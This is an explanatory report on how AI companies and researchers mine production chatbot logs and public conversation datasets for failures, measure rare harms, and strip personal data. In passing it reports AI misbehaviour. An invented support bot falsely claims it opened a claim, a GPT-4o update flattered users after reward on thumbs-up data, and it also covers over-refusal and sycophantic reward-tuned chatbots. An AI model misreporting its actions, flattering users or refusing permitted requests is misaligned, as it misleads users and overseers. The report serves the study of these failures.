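# Mining Production Conversations for Failures and Safety Training Data

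## What production conversations are and why they are hard to use

Production conversations are real people's exchanges with a deployed chatbot, as stored by the company that runs it. Engineers call the whole stream production traffic, to distinguish it from tests that staff write or other models generate. AI companies search this traffic for answers that went wrong and use what they find to train the next model and test it before release.

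Production conversations are attractive because they are realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its content filter and reports that models trained on public datasets performed poorly on the company's own traffic. Real prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate, whereas the public data tended to be short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. But the conversations that safety teams most want to study make up a tiny part of production traffic, which causes most of the difficulty in using it.

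### What a log contains

A stored conversation holds more than the visible chat. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a shared format for logging what AI applications do, lists the usual parts. An identifier links the messages of one conversation. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions to the model, such as its role and rules. The turns follow in order, each labeled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. A tool is software that the model can call, and a tool call consists of the tool's name and the inputs the model chose. In the format's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the location, the tool returns rain and 57°F, and the model reports this to the user in a sentence.

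The rest is metadata: the model the application requested and the one that responded, the settings, the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the reason the model stopped generating text. OpenTelemetry makes recording message text optional and warns that the text is likely to contain personal data. An operator who leaves the option off can count conversations and track costs but cannot study what went wrong in the conversations.

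### One conversation, from log to test case

In an invented example, a shop that sells lamps runs a support chatbot. Under its system prompt, the model must look up an order before discussing it and, if a parcel arrives incomplete, open a claim with the courier through a claims tool. A customer, Marta Lind, writes that order 48213 came with one lamp instead of two, and adds her phone number. The model calls the look-up tool, which returns an order for two lamps with the status "delivered". The model replies that it has opened a claim and that the second lamp will arrive on Thursday, but the log contains no call to the claims tool. Marta comes back to the same chat on Friday and is angry.

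Before anyone reads the conversation, software replaces the customer's name, phone number and order number with placeholders. It has to use the same placeholder for the order number throughout, so that a reviewer can still check that the model looked up the right order.

A language model given the shop's rules then reads the scrubbed record and labels the reply "claims an action that did not happen". A person confirms the label by comparing the promise with the list of tool calls. Marta's anger may have helped the search, but it doesn't prove the reply was wrong, since customers also get angry at correct answers. The reviewer must also check whether the model was at fault. If the claims tool had reported success without filing anything, the shop should repair the tool, because training the model on the case would only teach it to work around the broken tool.

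To make a training example, an engineer cuts the record just before the first wrong decision, which here comes after the look-up result. The engineer then writes a better continuation, with a call to the claims tool followed by a reply that reports what the tool returned and promises a date only if the tool gave one.

The same record could instead become a test case. The engineer keeps the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including one user message (here Marta's first complaint), and deletes the rest. A new model answers from that point with simulated tools, and a grader checks whether each action the model reports has a matching tool call. The shop should not use the same conversation for both training and testing, because a model trained on the corrected answer may pass the test from memory.

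*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pipeline of this kind at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. An outside model inspects conversations around the clock, and independent review confirms each failure before anyone acts on it. The team then separates the inspected model's errors from faults in tools or instructions. They cut each remaining conversation at the first wrong decision, pair it with a verified repair, and keep training failures separate from evaluation cases. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace. Even the lower rate is about one case in fifty, which is very common by the standards of safety work.

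### Reward, training example, evaluation

Marta's thumbs-down or angry message could also have become a score that training pushes the model to improve. Using logs as reward in this way has had mixed results. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Optimising for this prediction raised heart reactions by up to 28% in a live trial. Optimising too strongly produced a chatbot that closed its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar episode. An update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal made the model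 flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably contributed to this behaviour, along with other changes.

This report covers the use of logged conversations as training examples and as evaluation data. In training, the user's reaction at most flags a conversation for review, and the model learns from an answer that someone has checked. Evaluation data is used only to measure the model. The report discusses reward only where a method comes close to using it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, MIT and the University of Zurich, describes one such method. It compares what a model would write with and without access to the user's next message, and trains the model towards the version written with access. The method uses no score, but the correction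 comes straight from the user, who may be wrong.

Evaluation data also comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse in safety reports. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sampled ordinary ChatGPT traffic to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. The "Production Benchmarks" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are difficult conversations built around cases that existing models handled badly, and the card warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. A 10% failure rate that would be alarming on ordinary traffic might therefore be respectable on these benchmarks.

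### Classifiers, judges and the two ways to get a refusal wrong

The oldest tool for finding bad conversations in a log is the moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of harmful content. Markov and colleagues built one that covers eight categories, including self-harm and hateful threats. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. Recall is the share of truly harmful conversations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the classifier also flags more harmless conversations. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags, and confusing it with precision leads to bad mistakes.

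An LLM judge is a language model with written instructions to label or grade conversations. It costs more to run than a small classifier but can recognise failures that nobody has defined a category for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and received code that deleted entire rows. The judge flagged the response because the model should have asked what the user meant or chosen a safer default. Judges also make errors, so precision and recall apply to them too.

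Many of the failures these instruments are meant to detect involve refusals. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model's policy allows, as when a chatbot will not tell a gardener how to kill slugs. Under-refusal means complying with a request that the model should decline under its policy. Developers need to measure both, since a model that refused everything would never under-refuse.

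Testers provoke such failures with red-team prompts, which a person or a model writes to make a system fail. A jailbreak is a prompt that uses a device, such as a fictional frame, to try to make the model comply where it would otherwise refuse. A red-team prompt can be a jailbreak, but it can also be a blunt harmful question. Ordinary users write jailbreaks too, so logs contain them.

### Why rarity is the central difficulty

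Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives similar figures, estimating that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.04%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 40,000 that involve self-harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that because people use these models at such a large scale, events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent after release.

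Suppose a company runs a classifier over a million conversations, and 0.04% of them involve self-harm. That makes 400 true cases and 999,600 others. With 90% recall, the classifier flags 360 of the 400. With a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 9,996 of the others. Reviewers therefore have 10,356 flags to check, of which 360 are real, a precision of about 3.5%.

The general relation, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events of any kind, is

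precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence (the share of conversations that are truly harmful), r the recall and f the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The table holds the classifier fixed at 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | True cases per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
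|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.04% (self-harm) | 400 | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 0.017% (hateful threats) | 170 | 153 | 9,998 | 1.5% |

An engineer who had only tried the classifier on the balanced set would expect about one false alarm in ninety flags. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict misbehaviour before it happens, discusses this error, known as the base-rate fallacy. Better recall hardly helps, because a classifier that caught all 400 cases would still reach a precision of only 3.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while holding recall at 90% would raise precision to about 26%, but the higher threshold needed to do this normally lowers recall somewhat.

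A precision of 3.5% is still useful. A reviewer would have to read, on average, 2,500 randomly chosen conversations to find one self-harm case, but only 29 flagged ones. The hypothetical classifier's flags are therefore almost ninety times as likely to be right as random picks. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, GPT-5.1's flags had a slightly higher precision of 4.0%, but 2% of the entries were bad, so its flags were only twice as likely to be right as random picks.

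Missed cases are harder to deal with. The 40 that the classifier misses are among 989,644 unflagged conversations, about one in 25,000, so checking the claimed 90% recall on ordinary traffic would mean reading an enormous number of conversations. Developers usually estimate recall on test sets with a higher share of bad cases instead, and they use the current classifier to help choose which conversations people label next.

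Rarity also distorts counting. If the company reported its flag rate as the self-harm rate, the figure would be 1.04%, about 26 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations, this error comes mainly from the labeller's false-positive rate rather than its recall. Analysts can correct for the false-positive rate, but only if they know it precisely. Here, a team that believed it was 0.9% instead of 1% would get a corrected estimate of 0.15%, nearly four times the true rate. Published prevalence figures this small should have wide margins of error, and OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

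Some failures are also so rare that even a large sample will probably miss them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Production conversations also contain personal data. Users put names, illnesses and their employers' business into chats, so a company has to remove this data before reuse and may have to leave some conversations out altogether. The way people use models changes too. OpenAI observed in 2025 that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year before. Labels are imperfect even when specialists provide them. The clinicians who rated mental-health replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Context can also reverse a label. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize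 context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request that looks ordinary alone may read very differently after earlier signs of distress. Logs contain only what users chose to ask the model they had, so old conversations may never reveal the failures that a new model's added abilities make possible.

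## Public collections of real chatbot conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely see production logs, so they work with conversations that users agreed to release or published themselves. The main collections are ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat, its successor WildChat-4.8M, Arena Human Preference 140K and ShareChat. None is a random sample of a commercial chatbot's traffic, and their contents depend heavily on why people used the service and what they knew about being recorded.

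### How the collections came about

ShareGPT, the earliest, came from a browser extension that let ChatGPT users publish a conversation as a link. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark built from real queries, puts ShareGPT at 90,700 conversations, but several versions of different sizes circulate. Users chose what to share, so dull and embarrassing conversations are probably missing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the collection holds isolated exchanges, so it can't be used to follow a person over time.

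*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to five commercial products. The researchers searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for addresses in the format each company uses for shared chats. An automated browser then opened every page and copied the conversation, along with the source citations and visible reasoning that text-only logs omit. The resulting dataset has 142,808 conversations, including 102,740 from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. The users did not know that researchers would collect their chats, so they had no reason to behave well for an observer, although they had already decided that these conversations were fit for others to see.

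LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a free website that ran from April to August 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, describe three ways to use the site: chat with one model, compare two anonymous models picked at random (the "Chatbot Arena"), or compare two models of one's choice. Visitors didn't have to register, and accepting the terms of use counted as consent. The site offered 25 models, but nearly half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an early open model that was the default, and only 7,304 are with GPT-4. Many visitors came to test the models, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat.

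The Arena site later became LMArena. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025, each recording which of two answers a user preferred. Since May 2025, users can continue the conversation after voting, and two newly drawn models then receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes therefore continue an earlier exchange, and one session contains 118 of them. A researcher who treats every row as a separate conversation will count the longest sessions many times.

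To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations. People could use them for free and without an account if they let the researchers publish their transcripts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users had to agree twice, the second time to a pop-up stating plainly that their data might be published. The release includes timestamps, the user's country and state, and a hashed IP address, which is a code that is always the same for a given internet address but doesn't reveal it.

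The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes WildChat, warns that the hosting site mostly attracts developers and other IT workers, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires an account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that some users may have been unable to afford ChatGPT or lived where it is banned. The geography fits this guess, since the largest shares after the United States (21.6%) come from Russia (15.6%) and China (10.0%).

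WildChat-4.8M continues the collection to July 2025 and adds newer OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1. Despite its name, the public version has only 3,199,860 conversations. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the publishers made it by removing 1.54 million toxic conversations, almost a third of the total, from a fuller release with gated access. Someone who looks for harmful requests in the public version will mostly find the ones that the filter missed.

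| Collection | Conversations | Period | Languages | Models | User identifier | Licence | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 77,000–94,000, depending on the copy | In use by March 2023 | 41 | ChatGPT | None | — | Rare |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | April–August 2023 | 154 | 25, mostly open | None released (210,479 IP addresses counted) | — | Kept and tagged |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | April 2023–April 2024 | 68 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Hashed IP (204,736) | AI2 ImpACT | Kept |
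| WildChat-4.8M | 3,199,860 public; about 4.74 million gated | April 2023–July 2025 | 76 (public) | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, o1 | Hashed IP (1.83 million public) | ODC-By (public) | Removed from the public version |
| Arena 140K | 135,634 votes | April–July 2025 | Over 100 | 53 | Session only | CC BY 4.0 | — |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023–October 2025 | 95 | Five products | Perplexity only | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Kept |

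The model count and licence for Arena 140K come from Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *Arena 140K*. The language counts are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues count 65, using different software and ignoring languages with 100 or fewer prompts.

### What people asked for

The papers that introduced the two largest early collections seem to describe different populations. Zheng and colleagues grouped prompts from 100,000 LMSYS conversations into 20 clusters and concluded that most questions were about coding and software. Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations as creative or assisted writing and only 6.7% as coding.

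Much of this contrast comes from the labelling. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) had a language model label English conversations from both collections using the same scheme, which allows several topics per conversation. Technology came up in 45.3% of WildChat conversations and 46.5% of LMSYS ones. Arts and entertainment still differed, coming up in 62.1% of WildChat conversations and 36.3% of LMSYS ones. Technology was far more common in ShareGPT, at 66.1%.

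LMArena's data had a similar problem. The share of prompts that ask a model to follow detailed instructions appeared to fall sharply, but this was mainly because the company had switched to a stricter labelling model, and users' behaviour had changed much less.

ShareChat covers five chatbot products, so it can be used to compare them. Averaged across the five, 39.6% of user requests sought information, but on Perplexity, which is built around web search, 63.3% did. Claude had the largest share of requests for technical help, at 17.0%, but its sample of 946 conversations is weak evidence about Claude's users in general.

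WildChat is the most multilingual of the early collections. English makes up 53% of its turns (a turn is one user message with its reply), Chinese 13%, and Russian 12%. English makes up 78% of turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92% in ShareGPT. In ShareChat, 62% of the conversations are in English and 18% are in Japanese.

Most conversations are short. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 2.0 turns and WildChat 2.5, and about 59% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange. Conversations that users chose to share are longer, averaging 3.5 turns in ShareGPT and 4.6 in ShareChat, perhaps because people are more inclined to publish productive conversations.

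Suh and Chang's labelling model marked 10–13% of conversations in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT as having no clear task. Such conversations, which include greetings and tests, make success harder to measure. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) labelled 300 WildChat conversations by hand for whether the model had completed the user's task, and agreed with each other on only 62%. They disagreed mostly over exchanges such as a user writing "Hi" and the model asking how it could help. A model trained on such labels would partly learn to recognise small talk.

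### How much of it is toxic

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over WildChat: OpenAI's moderation service, which grew out of work by Markov and colleagues, and Detoxify, an open-source model. OpenAI's service flagged 6.05% of user turns and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. At least one classifier flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Most of the turns the researchers read that only one classifier had flagged were toxic, so each classifier had missed many toxic turns. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's service flagged, so an overall toxicity rate is a poor guide to how often threats or self-harm appear.

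OpenAI's classifier flags 0.16% of user turns as toxic in ShareGPT, 2.9% in ShareChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. This order makes sense because people seldom publish their most offensive chats under a link they created, while WildChat offered free and anonymous use. The exact gaps are less reliable, since Zhao and colleagues based the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure on only 1,000 examples and OpenAI has changed its classifier over the years.

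Counting whole conversations gives higher rates, because one flagged message from either side is enough. By this rule, 54,427 of the million LMSYS conversations (5.4%) are unsafe. Only 863 of them are flagged for self-harm. Self-harm is so rare in the data that many of these flags could be false alarms, and the classifier also misses cases. To test for missed cases, Zheng and colleagues built a small benchmark around toxic messages that one version of OpenAI's service had failed to flag. On a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, the next version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71.

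Users who write harmful messages are also spread unevenly across models. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the classifier flagged a user message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B but in 3% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that the same classifier labelled every conversation, so differences between models do not come from different detectors. Because they can still come from different users, simply counting harmful replies would make Vicuna-33B look much worse partly because of what people asked it.

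### Scripts, templates and shared addresses

The most serious defect of WildChat-4.8M is that programs generated much of it. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, which they define as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Together, these templates make up 39% of the public release. The most common, with 200,698 conversations, is a prompt for the model to play an AI named Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Others are for screening job advertisements, tagging terms in financial text or tidying up lists of ingredients. Hicke and Tomlinson call this "API-like" use because it resembles software sending requests to a model rather than a person chatting.

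Nine of the ten most common templates appear in bursts after August 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore drop all later data from their main analysis, which also removes most conversations with the newest models. The sudden jump in traffic may explain why the average user message is 296 tokens long in WildChat but almost 2,000 in the public WildChat-4.8M, since programs pasting in whole documents would produce messages of about that length.

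Templates can create trends unrelated to how people change. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) drew about 1,000 English conversations a month from WildChat-4.8M and had a language model rate how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot. Two templates made up 22% of the sample: the Blockman Go chat and a prompt for writing image descriptions that had gone viral in 2023. The model rated nearly all users of the viral prompt as moderately skilled, so when the prompt became less popular, moderate skill seemed to decline. The Blockman Go conversations then produced a steep rise in the least skilled group in mid-2025. Potts and Sudhof removed both templates for most of their analysis, but they note that a company running such a service would want to know about them.

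Cleaning the data can remove most of it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives the count at each step for the public release:

| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Public release | 3,199,860 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Remove conversations already in WildChat-1M | 2,110,103 |
| Keep English only | 1,016,665 |
| Remove frequently repeated openings | 247,830 |

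Fewer than 8% remain after filtering, although the third step only removes overlap with the older collection. The final filter compares sequences of seven words, so it may also discard common requests from real people who happen to begin them the same way.

Other collections need cleaning too. Zheng and colleagues found two LMSYS clusters full of near-identical prompts, which they suspect came from scripts. Suh and Chang's filters removed 46% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 5–7% in ShareGPT, ShareChat and Arena 140K. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) deletes every WildChat conversation that mentions any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, because one user had written about them so often.

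Hashed IP addresses are a poor substitute for user accounts. People in an office or university may share one address, and a phone's address may change during a conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 of 1.83 million addresses, but those accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public release.

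### Who comes back, and who never came

*Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users, identified by IP address, have only one conversation, though some surely returned from another address. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) identified 2,032 users who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. These users settled on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, and wording from their early sessions recurred 5 to 50 times as often as otherwise expected. They experimented with phrasing again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

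Hicke and Tomlinson also checked habits against a mainstream product, using logs from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom Microsoft identifies by account and cookies. These individuals, too, changed little over six months in 2024. The population changed much more, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A company therefore cannot conclude that its existing users have learned anything just because its average conversation has become more complex.

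The comparison also gives the clearest measure of how unusual WildChat's users are. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing accounted for 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was less common in WildChat, at 0.6% compared with 3.2% in Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Differences between the products also contribute to the gap, since people often used Copilot to look things up or reach a website.

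### Dataset signatures

These collections differ in more than topic and language. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which dataset a conversation came from. They used 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets: the six above and HH-RLHF, for which Anthropic paid people to write to a model. They hid the models' replies and deleted marks that gave away the source, such as the placeholders that replace names in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

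The classifier can identify which dataset a conversation came from mostly by the user's first message. In a test with WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, its accuracy was 72.5% with all the user's messages and 68.8% with the first one alone. Using only the number of turns and words gave 38.8%, little better than the 33.3% expected by chance. Suh and Chang then compared pairs of datasets using subsets matched on topic, type of task, kind of follow-up and length, and accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Reweighting WildChat to match the topics of another service would therefore not make it representative of that service's users.

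These signatures affect tests of new models. Developers increasingly train language models to play the user, so they can test an assistant in long conversations without recruiting people. Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on each dataset and had it bring the same 100 school mathematics problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 9.6% with the simulator trained on WildChat and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat. When they compared two assistants, the two scored almost the same with the WildChat simulator, but one scored 10.4 points higher with the ShareGPT simulator. The experiment cannot show which simulator is closest to real users, so a result from only one of them is hard to generalise.

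### Choosing a collection for a question

WildChat is the best choice for research that depends on when messages were sent. Its timestamps let Zhao and colleagues see that the share of toxic replies dropped sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals, notes that WildChat also records the exact model version and sampling settings, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers. Researchers using LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore cannot adjust for the date or tell whether many similar conversations came from one user. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used WildChat's timestamps to study how response time affects whether people continue a chat, but it could not use WildChat to study satisfaction because users gave no ratings.

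Arena 140K has ratings and suits questions about which answers people prefer. However, its voters came to compare models, and the answers they preferred may still be wrong or unsafe. LMSYS-Chat-1M and the gated WildChat release are the natural sources for studying harmful requests, as long as researchers treat the moderation flags as a starting point. ShareGPT can supply varied training examples, as it did for Vicuna, but it cannot show how often anything occurs in ChatGPT's traffic.

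ShareChat is useful where the product's interface matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) combined it with WildChat to study how people check what a chatbot tells them. Of the replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% used language that appeals to research, experts or other authorities, 1.33% contained a written-out web address, and 28.7% were questioned or disputed by users. The last figure misses any checking done outside the chat, because the records do not show whether someone clicked on a source or looked elsewhere.

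Searching the public WildChat-4.8M dataset for rare faults is possible but expensive. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, used a small model to screen the 1.4 million English queries because having a leading model read them all would have cost too much. Two stronger models then judged the remaining queries, leaving 1,047 candidates. Such a search can show that a fault occurs and provide test cases for it, but the number found does not measure how common the fault is.

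Researchers cannot use any of these collections to estimate how common a behaviour is among chatbot users as a whole. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) notes that its WildChat figures describe the Australians in the dataset and do not represent national use. Companies that study their own logs have a much better basis for such estimates. Williams and colleagues also found that recent ChatGPT traffic predicts a new model's failures more accurately than WildChat does. They have not tested whether public chats would work for agents that use tools.

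## Removing personal data before conversations are reused

A company reusing its own logs must first decide which conversations it may use. It then removes or replaces anything that could identify users, a process called de-identification. Account numbers are easy to remove because they are stored in their own fields. Names and phone numbers are harder because users type them anywhere in a conversation. Combinations of ordinary details that identify one person without naming anyone are the hardest to remove.

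### Which conversations are eligible

The first filter is usually the user's own privacy setting. For the release forecasts by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who let it use their data to improve its models (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). To forecast how coding agents would behave, it used 120,000 sessions from its own employees instead.

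The filter should also check the account type and chat mode before any text reaches a research database. Business customers often have contracts that limit what the provider may do with their data, and someone who opens a temporary chat doesn't expect the company to keep it for research.

Each exclusion also changes which failures can be found in the data. If people turn off data sharing before they discuss an illness, bad medical advice will be less common in the remaining logs than in actual use. Leaving out business accounts hides failures that mainly occur in office work.

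Flagged conversations may fall under a separate rule, because a company has to know which account a conversation came from to warn or ban the user. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes two versions of Clio, a system that summarises how people use the company's models. In research runs, employees see only aggregate patterns, not raw conversations. In safety runs, staff can trace results back to individual accounts, so Anthropic restricts these results to a small number of authorised people. A training example rarely needs the link to an account, and a team can remove it when copying a flagged conversation into a training set.

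### Account identifiers

Engineers next delete the account number, email address, device details and IP address from the record. They can replace the account number with a code instead if they need to know which conversations came from the same person, for example to avoid putting one person's chats in both the training set and the test set.

Hashing an IP address alone is a weak way to make such a code. The older and still common IPv4 format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone who knows the hash function can compute the code for every address and look up the match. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this, but the code still links a user's conversations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could use WildChat's hashed addresses and browser details to connect conversations from one user. If one of those conversations contains the user's name, all of them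 can be traced to that person.

### Finding identifiers in the text

The simplest detectors match text against patterns for email addresses or card numbers. Entity recognisers are models that use the surrounding words to identify the names of people, places and organisations. Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines the two methods. Zhao and colleagues used it with their own rules to clean WildChat in ten languages.

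More recent detectors adapt language models to the task. OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter in April, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. It labels every token of a text in a single pass, using the words on both sides of it, and then joins the labeled tokens into passages. Its eight categories include private names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. On a large synthetic benchmark, it had 94% precision and 98% recall, counted by token.

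Other tests give much lower figures. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on tutoring dialogues, and *REDACT* (2026) measured how well detectors find the most sensitive kinds of personal information.

| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Customer support, English | 46% | 84% |
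| Privacy Filter | Medical questions, synthetic | 32% | 82% |
| Privacy Filter | Financial documents, English | 64% | 49% |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring dialogues | 25% | 75% |
| Presidio | Most sensitive details in *REDACT* | — | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Most sensitive details in *REDACT* | — | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most sensitive details in *REDACT* | — | 77% |

Some of the low precision comes from how the benchmarks define personal data. The medical question benchmark, for instance, counts only details about the person asking, so a detector that correctly finds a relative's name is marked wrong. The tutoring result is a real failure, because Presidio mistook mathematical notation for identifiers and deleted content that researchers wanted to study. Several language models found about as many of the identifiers in the tutoring data with far fewer false alarms.

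Privacy Filter detects data in fixed formats much better than it detects names. On the customer-support text, Uppala measured a combined precision and recall score of 0.98 for email addresses but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a detector with 42 categories, lists other things that make detection difficult, such as email signatures, quoted replies and text that mixes languages, all of which users paste into chatbots.

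Results for other languages conflict. Uppala found scores near zero for names in Persian and Ukrainian, while OpenAI reports recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian on synthetic text. Uppala's sentences came from encyclopedias and news, where many names probably belong to public figures, and Privacy Filter is designed not to remove those names. The English score on this material was also low, at 0.40. But OpenAI also found lower recall in Arabic (72%) than in English (96%) when a phrase such as "my phone number is" came just before the identifier.

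Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used 100,000 real WildChat conversations to set each detector's thresholds so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them in any category. With these thresholds, their own model found 98% of credit card numbers in a synthetic benchmark, while detectors from NVIDIA and Fastino found 69% and 57%. Their model covers 12 kinds of structured identifier but does not cover names or postal addresses.

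Their comparison also shows that recall depends heavily on the labels used to measure it. The same model output had 92% recall on social security numbers from several countries by Hsu and Berlin's labels, but 24% by the benchmark's original labels. The original labels count many bare numbers with nothing nearby to show what they are. A company should therefore write down what it wants removed before it compares detectors.

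### What users leave in their chats

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, looked for personal data left in WildChat after Presidio had cleaned it. They ran Microsoft Azure's commercial detector on about 5,000 English conversations, one per hashed IP address. It flagged possible personal data in more than 70% of the queries.

That figure overstates how many users someone could identify. Most detections were names of people and organisations, and many of the names may belong to fictional characters, since WildChat contains much storytelling. Email, postal and IP addresses were the rarest types, but when the researchers checked them by hand, almost all were correct and many belonged to real people. Most of the passages labelled as international bank account numbers were access keys for online services, which are also unsafe to publish, and none were bank account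 numbers.

What users disclose depends partly on the task. The detector flagged personal data in 48% of translation requests, probably because people paste whole letters and documents. Almost 15% of conversations touched on a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Detectors of names and numbers aren't built to find these topics.

### How many identifiers get through

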